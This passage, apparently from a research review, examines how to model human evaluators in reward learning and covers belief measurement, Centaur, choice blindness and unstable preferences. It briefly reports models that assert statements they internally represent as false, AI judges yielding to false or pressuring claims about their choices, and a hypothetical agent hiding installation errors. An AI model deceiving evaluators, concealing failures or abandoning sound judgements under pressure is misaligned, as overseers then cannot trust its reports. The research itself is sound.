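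Neither option is convincing yet. Lang and Forré acknowledge that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing what its activations represent. Researchers have found models that assert a statement while internally representing it as false, so a model could imitate an evaluator who misses the vulnerability while its activations still represent it. The learner would then infer that the evaluator had seen the vulnerability and approved of it. An early copy of a model has its own blind spots, and there is no particular reason for them to match a person's.

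Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores. This is harmless in the log example, where the probabilities always add up to 1, so raising every weight by 10 raises every value by 10. The activations of a foundation model have no fixed total, so the same change could raise the values of some behaviours more than others. Lang and Forré present the scheme as preliminary and have not tested it. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known.

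### Measuring a belief separately from a want

All these corrections need a measurement of the evaluator's beliefs, which her feedback alone can't provide. A rating of 2.2 for a clean log could come from someone who is 90% confident and hates hidden failures, or from someone who is 60% confident and doesn't dislike hidden failures, valuing one at 1.

 

The most direct method is to ask her. Shaheen and colleagues did this with their slipping ratings, but a 4 out of 5 could express dread as well as a probability. A better question has an answer that someone can check, such as how many of the next 100 clean logs will turn out to be successes. Experimenters can also pay for accuracy. Suppose she states a probability q that an installation worked, and loses (1 − q)² dollars from a fixed payment if it did and q² dollars if it did not. If she believes 90%, her expected loss is

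$$0.9\,(1-q)^2 + 0.1\,q^2$$

which is smallest at q = 0.9. Honesty pays best, however much she cares about the installation itself. This assumes that she wants the money, isn't trying to avoid risk and has nothing else riding on the outcome, but these assumptions are much weaker than a full account of her wants.

Asking evaluators about a belief can also change it. An evaluator who has never considered that an agent might hide its errors may start to suspect it when asked how often it happens. Shaheen and colleagues collected participants' ratings just before the games, so the question could have made participants think harder about slipping. Experimenters could check for this by asking a random half of the evaluators before they give feedback and the other half afterwards.

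Another approach is to measure what the evaluator wants first, by having her rate outcomes that the experimenter describes in full, so that she has no doubt about what happened. Suppose she gives 3 to a successful installation and −5 to a failed one where the agent hid the error. If she then rates a clean log at 2.2, her belief that the installation worked must be (2.2 + 5)/(3 + 5) = 90%. If she states a belief of 60% when asked, something in the model is wrong. She may be misreporting her belief, or she may value a clean log for some other reason, such as its tidiness.

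An evaluator's beliefs can also change after they are measured. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for modelling uncertain or error-prone people assume that those people's policies stay fixed over time. But if the evaluator discovers a few hidden failures and her confidence in clean logs drops from 90% to 60%, the value she places on them falls from 2.2 to −0.2, and she starts to prefer the honest report. What she wants hasn't changed, but a learner that assumes fixed beliefs will treat her earlier and later choices as contradictory and average them.

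## How can a model of judgement be tested against real people?

An evaluator who chooses the confident answer 73% of the time may want confidence or may overrate it, and both explanations predict her choices equally well. So a model that predicts choices badly is wrong, but predicting them well isn't enough to show that a model is right. Researchers can also run other tests, each of which exposes a different kind of mistake.

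| Test | What a failure would reveal | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices the model has not seen | The model misdescribes how people choose | Which part of a choice is a want |
| Recover known values from simulated people | The data or the method cannot separate wants from errors | Whether real people follow the model |
| Infer a reward that the experimenters set | The model mistakes errors for wants, or the reverse | Whether people pursue their own wants in the same way |
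| Change one cause, such as time pressure | The parameters do not mean what their names suggest | Whether that cause produces errors |
| Predict new tasks and new people | The model fits only one setting | Which part of a choice is a want |
| Ask people if they endorse the result | People reject what the system does for them | Whether the way of asking swayed them |

### How much there is to predict

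A model's average loss, the score used in the delivery-van study, should be compared with the loss of a noisy-rational model fitted to the same data. It should also be compared with the lowest loss any model could achieve, which is above zero because people are inconsistent.

If evaluators choose A over B 73% of the time and nothing else distinguishes one choice from another, a perfect model has a loss of

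$$-0.73 \ln 0.73 - 0.27 \ln 0.27 \approx 0.583$$

Psychologists call the best performance any model could achieve the *noise ceiling*. Guessing between two options gives a log loss of 0.693, so if the best achievable loss is 0.584, a model that scores 0.60 has captured about 85% of the possible improvement over guessing. Evaluators often change their answers, so psychologists can estimate the ceiling by showing the same people the same comparison twice. Showing it to different people gives another ceiling, which applies to models that don't know who is choosing. If half of the evaluators always choose A and the other half always choose B, such a model can only guess, while a model that knows who is choosing could be right every time.

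Few datasets repeat the same questions often enough to show how much of people's choices is random. Researchers usually train a flexible neural network on a large number of choices instead. If the network predicts choices that a psychological model misses, those choices were not random.

### Ten thousand gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, applied this idea to risky choice. They ran the gambling experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe and analysed choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles. They then fitted neural networks to these choices, each constrained only by the assumptions of a particular theory. Under expected utility theory, for example, the network could learn any curve for the value of money but had to weight each outcome by its true probability. This tests the best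 possible version of each theory, not just the formula its inventors chose.

| What the network could learn | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| The value of each outcome (expected utility theory) | 81.41% |
| Distorted probabilities as well (prospect theory) | 82.33% |
| Any rule that uses both gambles together | 84.81% |
| A mixture of classic theories | 84.15% |

The largest improvement in prediction came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. This is a problem for the noisy-rational model, because if the value of A changes with the option next to it, no single number r(A) will predict people's choices. The value people place on a language model's answer may or may not depend on the alternative in this way, but developers who learn rewards from pairs of answers and then use them to score single answers assume that it does not.

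The mixture model shows which gambles bring out particular biases. It blends two curves for money, only one of which shows loss aversion, and two for probability, only one of which gives rare events too much weight. The blend depends on the gambles on offer, so a learner that always corrected for the same amount of loss aversion would sometimes correct for a bias that people were not showing.

The amount of data also affects which theory performs best. In a 2015 competition that provided choices for 90 pairs of gambles, psychological models tended to beat standard machine-learning methods, as Ho and Griffiths report. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models won. Peterson and colleagues found a similar reversal between two versions of prospect theory, where one was better with small datasets and slightly worse with large ones. A model of judgement that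 performs best on a few hundred comparisons may do so because it is simple.

Large datasets have their own peculiarities. A network trained on laboratory choices has a squared error of about 0.005 on new laboratory problems and 0.028 on the online problems that Peterson and colleagues collected. The online participants' choices were closer to 50:50, particularly when one gamble was clearly better than the other. Adding guesswork and extra noise to the laboratory network accounts for more than half of the discrepancy. The mixture of theories model has a separate rule for clearly inferior gambles, which it assumes people choose with a fixed probability. That rule may partly describe inattentive online workers.

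Peterson and colleagues say that turning their descriptive theory into a normative one will require human ingenuity. Their data show when people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but not whether people would be better off if they stopped.

### Centaur

Later work has extended this approach beyond gambling. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues found that a neural network predicted over 90,000 decisions in two-player games better than leading theories of strategy did. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues present Centaur as a single model for predicting behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

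Centaur is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained to predict which keys participants pressed in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments were converted into text transcripts, each giving the instructions, what the participant saw and which key the participant pressed. The collection, called Psych-101, contains over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. A tenth of the participants were held back for testing.

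On these participants, Centaur's loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also transferred to some new tasks. The training data included a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and in a new experiment that replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the specialised model.

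Critics question whether Centaur makes these predictions for the right reasons. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports that, on four tasks, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did when experimenters removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the record, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. However, its predictions were less accurate than with the original instructions. The people in the transcripts had also never received the order to press J, so ignoring it helped predict their choices, even though doing so would poorly simulate someone who had received it.

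In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test on eight smaller models they had trained on the same data. They removed parts of the text from 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained.

| What the models could read | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
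| The layout and past choices, with details of stimuli and outcomes hidden | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

The models evidently relied on information about what participants had seen and what had happened to them. But missing information alone should not make predictions worse than guessing, and the negative figures mean that they were worse. Some of the loss therefore probably came from the altered transcripts being unlike anything in training.

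The other dispute is about what accurate prediction can establish. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur as a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar behaviour is not enough to infer a similar mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur lacks basic human limitations and so behaves implausibly when experimenters change a task in simple ways. Oh and Gobet agree that such models explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice.

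A more specific problem for reward inference is that Centaur contains no reward function to infer. It maps a transcript to the probability of the next choice, without separating what the person wants from everything else that affects the choice. Researchers could describe in the transcript what the person wants and see how the predictions change, but they would first have to check that real people who want the same thing choose as predicted.

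Centaur is more useful as an estimate of how well any model could predict people's choices. *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) proposes comparing a flexible network with a readable model, one choice at a time. The choices that only the network predicts show what the readable model is missing. In an example with Centaur, people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. A language model generated the rule that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. Most of the gap came from people who had sided with a better expert against the majority. A readable rule that blended the two strategies scored 71.7.

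This method works only where the ceiling is reliable. Oh and Gobet's eight main models had losses between 0.51 and 0.54 on experiments they had trained on, but between 0.79 and 1.03 on 18 new experiments. A network of this kind can therefore show how predictable people are in familiar experiments, but it may badly underestimate how predictable they are in a new task such as comparing two essays.

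### Testing the method on simulated people

Before collecting human data, researchers can check whether their method would estimate a model's parameters correctly if the model were true. In this check, called *parameter recovery*, they simulate people's choices using known parameter values, fit the model to those choices, and compare the fitted values with the known ones.

Suppose simulated evaluators value accuracy at 1.5 and add 0.8 for a confident tone. If the accurate answer in every pair is also the confident one, they choose it with probability logistic(1.5 + 0.8), or 91%. These choices determine only the sum, 2.3, so the fit could equally return 0.3 for accuracy and 2.0 for tone. If the accurate answer is instead the cautious one in half of the pairs, evaluators choose the accurate answer in those pairs with probability logistic(1.5 − 0.8), or 67%. The two percentages together determine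 both values.

Simulations also show how much data a study needs. With 20 pairs of each kind, the standard error on the bonus is about 0.46, so an experimenter could not reliably tell a bonus of 0.8 from no bonus. With 2,000 pairs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.05. If a hundred evaluators each judge 20 pairs of each kind, the experimenter might therefore measure their average bonus quite precisely but learn very little about any one evaluator's bonus.

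*Model recovery* applies the same check to rival models. Researchers simulate data from each model, fit every model to each simulated dataset, and count how often the model that produced the data fits best. If two models fit best equally often whichever one produced the data, the experiment can't distinguish them. In the study of users choosing between advisers, the classifier that identified biased users only half the time failed a test of this kind.

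### Setting the reward and changing one cause

In an *induced-reward* task, experimenters tell people what to want and usually pay them accordingly. They can then compare the reward function a model infers with the true one. The delivery-van study and the calibration with coloured squares both worked this way. This is the most direct test of whether a model separates wants from errors, because a model fails if it infers the wrong rewards, even if it predicts choices well.

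Paying participants to pursue a chosen reward doesn't fully control what they want. Some want to finish quickly, and others may refuse to hit a sheep for any amount of money. Excluding these participants makes the payments a better guide to what the rest wanted, but it also makes the sample less like the people whose wants a real system would have to infer. Paying for gambles doesn't fully set the reward either, since a participant may dread losing money, which the payment scheme leaves out.

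Experimenters can also change one cause and check that only the corresponding parameter changes. In the drift-diffusion model, time pressure should make people less cautious without changing how much better they find one answer than the other. For example, an evaluator's boundary, which represents their caution, might fall from 2 to 1 while their reward gap stays at 0.25.

| | Boundary | Chooses A | Mean decision time |
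|---|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |
| Time pressure | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |

A noisy-rational learner with a fixed β would infer that the gap between the answers had halved. The drift-diffusion model passes if it infers a gap of 0.25 from both rows. If people under time pressure also stop reading the second half of each answer, the inferred gap will change, and the model will need a part that describes what they read.

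The same logic applies to beliefs and frames. The texts about slippery ground were meant to change what participants expected without changing how much they disliked falling into holes. An experimenter could also describe the same answer as having 9 correct claims out of 10 or 1 false claim out of 10. If the penalty people give for errors depends on the description, a model that treats it as a fixed preference is wrong.

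### Asking people about the result

All these tests concern people's choices, but the purpose of reward inference is to build a system that does what people want. Researchers should therefore also ask people whether they accept what the system does. For example, if a learner treats an evaluator's preference for confident prose as an error, the evaluator can read the plainer answers it now produces and say whether they are better.

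An evaluator's verdict can conflict with her earlier choices, and the conflict doesn't show which is right. In *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, a talk on assumptions about human behaviour, Kirk notes that what people choose often conflicts with what they say they prefer, especially about the social abilities of AI systems. People may also endorse any change that comes with a good explanation. To check for this, researchers can offer some evaluators a system altered at random, with an equally persuasive explanation. If 60% endorse the real correction and 58% endorse the random one, the endorsements are very weak evidence that the correction is right.

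### A study of language-model answers

One fairly small study could include these tests. Suppose researchers want to test the model in which evaluators add a bonus to confident answers. In a plausible rival model, evaluators give no such bonus but miss errors in confident prose, as the crowdworkers who checked assertive answers seem to have done.

The researchers write answers to factual questions and plant the errors themselves, so they know which answers are accurate. Evaluators choose the answer they would pass on to a client. They earn $1.50 if its main claim is correct and $1 if it includes a date the client asked for. Suppose that β is 1 when rewards are in dollars and that the bonus is 0.8. Suppose also that evaluators in the rival model notice every error in a cautious answer but only 53% of errors in a confident one, and that they choose at random when they miss an error.

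| Pair | Prediction | Bonus | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and cautious, or wrong and confident | Choose the accurate one | 67% | 67% |
| Accurate and confident, or wrong and cautious | Choose the accurate one | 91% | 82% |
| Both accurate, one confident | Choose the confident one | 69% | 50% |

The models make the same predictions for the pairs in the top row, so a study that used only those pairs could not show which model is right. Their predictions differ most for the pairs in the bottom row. If 200 evaluators each judge eight such pairs, the study will have 1,600 comparisons and, assuming these are independent, a standard error between 1 and 2 percentage points. A result near 50% would refute the bonus model, even if it had predicted everything else well.

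The payments provide another check. Suppose evaluators choose an answer with the date over one without it 73% of the time when the two are otherwise alike. A noisy-rational learner trained only on these pairs and those in the top row will infer that accuracy is worth 0.7 and the date 1.0, so it will score a wrong answer with the date above an accurate one without it, although the evaluators earn more from the accurate one. A learner with the right bonus infers 1.5 for accuracy, which matches the payment. If adding the bonus moves the inferred value further from the payment, the correction has made the inference worse.

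A random half of the evaluators would also receive a sheet that marks every error. In this group, the share choosing the accurate answer in the top row should rise from 67% to 82% if evaluators had been missing errors, and stay at 67% if they had been giving a bonus. A result in between would suggest both models are partly right. The sheet might also make evaluators suspicious of confident writing in general, which would show up in the pairs where both answers are accurate.

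The researchers would then hold all the parameters fixed and predict how new evaluators judge longer answers on a different subject. Finally, they would train one system with the correction and one without it. Evaluators would compare the two systems' answers to open-ended questions, with no labels and with time to check the facts. If they consistently prefer the uncorrected system under these conditions, its developers have no good reason to apply the correction, even if the bonus is real.

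### Language models as stand-ins for evaluators

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers may want to use language models in place of participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well the models stand in for people using Psych-201, a larger collection that covers over 200,000 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images.

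The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models that follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the gap has been growing. In the Qwen family it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. It was widest in experiments on language and reasoning, which are probably the most similar to judging an answer.

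Binz and colleagues suggest that training language models to give correct answers overwrites human heuristics and biases. They cite earlier work in which newer models tended not to show the human-like biases of early ones. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models are highly rational overall, and that groups of them are more uniform than groups of people.

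A language model could behave rationally itself and still predict other people's mistakes. But one that overestimates people's rationality would be particularly misleading as a stand-in for them here, because it would make the noisy-rational model look accurate and its rivals look unnecessary.

Too little variety also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose real evaluators choose A 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1.0, and simulated ones choose it 95% of the time. The simulation correctly predicts the majority's choice but implies a gap of 2.9. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) lists this loss of variance among the known problems of using language models in behavioural science. Its model, Chiron, is trained on both questionnaires and experiments, and is meant to reproduce the spread of people's answers as well as the average.

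Describing a particular person to the model does not solve the problem. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the transcripts, and the effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Training on human choices worked better, and Centaur, the model trained this way, predicted people in new experiments better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

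Simulated subjects can be used to find flaws in a study before real people take part. They can't show that a descriptive model is correct, because even if their responses match its predictions, both may be wrong about people in the same way.

### From gambles to long answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks in which the experimenter can write down everything that matters. Eleven numbers were enough to describe each pair of gambles in the 2015 competition. A 2,000-word answer cannot be described so completely. Two evaluators may read different parts of it, care about different features and disagree about whether a claim is true. When an agent has worked for several hours, the evaluator may see only the agent's own summary.

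*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that researchers have rarely applied the literature on biases to open-ended evaluation of language. It is therefore unclear whether a bias measured on gambles has the same size, or even the same direction, when someone judges an essay. Psych-101 and Psych-201 can't answer this because, as Oh and Gobet point out, neither follows the same person across experiments. Researchers therefore can't use them to check whether people who dread losing money also penalise bad answers heavily.

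In a better dataset, the same people would do several tasks of increasing realism. They could start with gambles, go on to short factual answers and long reports with planted errors, and finish with logs of an agent's work in which the researchers have hidden a fault. Before fitting anything to a new task, the researchers would predict its judgements using parameters fitted on the earlier ones. If the predictions hold for short answers but fail for long reports, the likely cause is how people read and search, which models of gambling leave out.

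Planted errors also have limits. An invented date is easy to insert and check, but the worst flaw in a real report may be a bad assumption that experts disagree about. Researchers then have no agreed answer to compare with the inferred reward, so they have to rely more on whether people still stand by their judgement after a closer look.

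## Is there a stable want behind the feedback?

Every model of judgement so far has treated feedback as a distorted reading of a reward function that the evaluator already had. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot single out that function. A more radical objection is that, for many questions, the function doesn't exist. An evaluator comparing two answers may build a judgement from whatever she happens to notice, rather than recall how much she values each one, so that a different wording or set of options would have led her to a different judgement. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*. If hers is constructed, removing a bias from her choice doesn't reveal an earlier preference between the answers, because she had none until someone asked.

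### Answers that depend on the question

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described *preference reversals*. Suppose one bet has a 90% chance of winning $4 and another has a 30% chance of winning $12, so both are worth $3.60 on average. Many people choose the likelier win, yet put a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize. Rewards inferred from their choices would therefore rank the two bets in the opposite order from rewards inferred from their prices.

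One could keep the reward function and attribute the inconsistency to the prices, perhaps because people naming a price start from the prize and adjust it too little. But one could equally attribute it to the choices, because people picking a bet give too much weight to the odds. Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking to consult, so they use whichever considerations seem relevant at the time.

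*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this literature to AI feedback and lists other effects of the same kind. People choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when they hear that 10% die. The order of presentation and irrelevant extra options also influence their choices.

Adding an option can change how people choose between the existing ones, which contradicts the noisy-rational model. Suppose evaluators split evenly between answer A, which is accurate but long, and answer B, which is short but vague. If answer C is added, which is as long as A and less accurate, it can take some of the votes under the model, but the odds between A and B stay at 1 to 1. In experiments on consumer products, though, an option like C tends to draw people towards the option that clearly beats it, which here is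 A. If evaluators behaved the same way, and 60% chose A, 35% chose B and 5% chose C, the odds between A and B would be about 1.7 to 1.

### Swapping people's choices

People can also be wrong about why they chose, or even about what they chose. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts this study and tests whether people comparing AI replies notice when someone swaps their choice.

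Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of their choices, a page showed one reply by itself and asked them to justify selecting it. For each participant, four of these pages showed the reply they had rejected. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, participants noticed 13% of swaps at the time.

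| What the justification referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| Something in the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Something in the swapped reply | 21% |
| Nothing specific | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed a reply that wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

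This is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than it may seem. The computer recorded each choice before the swap, so the swaps did not change the feedback. Participants never repeated a comparison, so someone who missed a swap might have made the same choice if asked again. Their justifications also referred to the original reply more often than to the swapped one. Language models sorted the justifications, and Wu reports that people checked all the results.

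Older studies outside AI come closer to showing that people construct their preferences. Johansson and colleagues found that secretly swapping the faces people had chosen influenced which faces they chose afterwards. Hall and colleagues found that secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted how those people intended to vote. In both studies, what people wanted later depended partly on what they believed they had chosen earlier.

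Wu also tested how unreliable feedback affects reward models by reversing a random share of the preferences in the Anthropic dataset. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies halved with 16% of labels reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. But the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

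Random reversals mostly shrink the inferred gaps without changing their order. If 73% of labels favour A and 30% of all labels are reversed at random, 59% still favour A. The inferred gap falls from 1.0 to 0.37, but A still ranks first. Reversing labels on close pairs did more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the small model changed its verdict on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed pairs had the largest gaps. This matters because people are most likely to construct a preference when a pair is close. But Wu chose how many labels to reverse, so the results don't estimate how much real feedback is unstable.

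Replacing people with AI judges did not reliably solve the problem. Fifteen language models chose between two replies and gave their reasons, and the experimenter then calmly congratulated them on preferring the other reply. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the models gave no reasons for their first choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, which suggests it had been checking the statement against its earlier text. When the experimenter instead said the other reply was much better and asked for a second look, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Many of these models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are now old, so current judges may behave differently.

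### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response. Each example below comes from one person in the PRISM dataset who rated the same AI reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of response | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
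| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms one on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen evaluators |
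| Genuine preference, though not always a settled one | A reply that agreed with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To tell them apart, they propose four checks: repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and comparing a person's answers to different questions about the same value. These checks would not reveal that one evaluator takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, since both could answer consistently.

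Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These figures don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also assigned the categories partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Even differing ratings of a greeting can be interpreted another way, because a person may rate a polite hello more highly after seeing several bad replies.

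A second dataset, PluriHarms, shows how much wording matters. In 281 cases, the same person rated the harmfulness of two requests that the researchers considered equivalent. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

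The less consistent annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just symmetrical noise. That may be right, but someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself could account for part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings. The researchers leave open whether excluding inconsistent people would improve a reward model.

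### Asking the same people again

Changing one's answer doesn't prove that one had no preference. The noisy-rational model predicts some changes even if the reward function is fixed. If an evaluator chooses A with probability p each time, independently, the probability that two of her answers agree is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If someone choosing between two options picks the better one with probability p, independently each time, the chance that they give the same answer twice is 61% when p is 0.73 and about 90% when p is 0.95. We would therefore expect people to change their answers often when the options are close and rarely when one is much better.

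Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated some pairs with the details in a different order. In the larger of their two studies, which recruited 82 people, they measured how often each person chose the patient they picked more often overall in a repeated pair. The average was about 99% or higher for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for controversial pairs. Someone who decided by coin toss 20 times would score about 59% on average, so even the controversial choices were far from random.

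People were less stable on the pairs they found difficult. A fixed reward function would explain this if the two options had similar rewards, but so would people constructing answers to hard questions on the spot. Boerstler and colleagues also found a change that is harder to explain by independent errors. When they fitted statistical models to a person's choices in different sessions, the models made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some people changed how they decided.

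Agreement was lower in a small retest of preferences between AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants repeated the task three days later and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, roughly the rate expected if everyone picked their favoured reply 80% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first rated the preferred reply "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

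A group can give reproducible answers even if its members do not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of human judgements about advertisements in AI responses, measured this by repeatedly splitting the data into random halves and estimating preferences from each. The reliability was 0.975 with labelled advertisements and 0.966 with unlabelled ones. A high score doesn't rule out biases that evaluators share, because those are reproducible too.

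### One person, several rewards

Even if an evaluator's answers never changed, it would still be unclear which psychological quantity they measured. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Butlin asks whether people have a reward function in the sense used in the psychology of learning, which is an innate tendency to treat some things, such as food, injury and company, as good or bad when learning what else to value. Such a function wouldn't score everything a person wants, because people have to learn to value books or a particular friend.

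This is an attractive target because a person's other values develop from it. It might also favour a good life. If real friendship and progress in learning are rewarding, a life with high reward would include friends, knowledge and achievement as well as food.

Butlin gives three reasons for doubt.

- The brain produces its own reward signals, so direct stimulation could produce a life of high reward that few people would call good.
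- Nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward.
- People seem to learn values through several systems at once, and if these use different reward functions, a person has no single one.

The argument about several systems depends on those systems having different reward functions. But one system might build habits from past rewards while another plans by imagining outcomes, and both could learn from the same reward. Someone who keeps reaching for sugar after deciding to give it up might have two conflicting reward functions, or one reward function and an outdated habit.

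The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that *wanting* something and *liking* it can also diverge. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food, but they still show facial signs of pleasure when someone puts sugar on their tongues. In people with addictions, craving for a drug can grow while enjoyment of it does not.

Daniel Kahneman drew a related distinction in economics between *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and *experienced utility*, how good or bad it feels at the time. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial. In another, the same people endured the same 60 seconds and then 30 more, during which the water became slightly warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain, apparently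 because they remembered it as less bad.

Each of these quantities would give a learner a different target. For example, a woman might watch short videos every evening and not enjoy them much.

| Target | Evidence a learner could use | What a system might then offer her |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | What she chooses | More videos |
| Wanting | Her cravings, and the effort she makes | More videos, however little she enjoys them |
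| Liking, or experienced utility | How she feels from moment to moment | A call to a friend |
| Remembered experience | How she rates the evening the next day | An evening that ends well |

All four could be stable, so retesting her wouldn't show which to use. Comparisons of AI answers measure something like decision utility. Treating her choice of videos as an error requires the normative assumption that enjoyment matters more than what she chooses, and a developer could reasonably assume the opposite.

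### Including the context in the model

A defender of reward inference can accept much of this evidence. The kidney study suggests that instability varies by question and that researchers can measure it. Many preferences are also stable. For example, people rarely change their minds about whether a correct answer is better than an obviously broken one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) emphasises how much preferences change, but reports that making a choice alters later preferences mostly when the original ones were weak or uncertain.

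A model of judgement can also account for context by adding a term for each wording, as it would for a confident tone. Suppose evaluators choose A 73% of the time with one wording and 50% with another. The model can predict both results, but this doesn't show which wording is neutral. A is better by 1.0 in log-odds if the first wording is neutral, by 0.5 if the two wordings bias evaluators equally in opposite directions, and not at all if the second is neutral.

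*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more structured model in which a person first evaluates each option by several standards, then decides how to weigh those standards in the current context, and finally chooses. For instance, an evaluator might give two answers fixed scores for accuracy and warmth but weigh accuracy and warmth differently for different users.

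| | Accuracy | Warmth | Total for a medical question (weights 1 and 0.5) | Total for a bereaved user (weights 0.2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Answer B | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Her preference reverses, although her standards and scores haven't changed. A learner that modelled her this way would have something stable to infer, and it could treat the change in weights as reasonable. Cases where only the description changes, as with survival and death rates, are harder because she probably wouldn't defend giving different answers.

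People may also be unable to weigh the options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people sometimes find two options so different that neither seems better, yet they don't seem equally good. If choices between such options split 50:50, a noisy-rational learner would assign them a reward gap of zero. Improving one option slightly can help tell whether they are equal or can't be compared. If A and B are equal and β is 1, making A better by 1 point should raise its share of choices to 73%. If the evaluator can't compare them, the share may hardly change.

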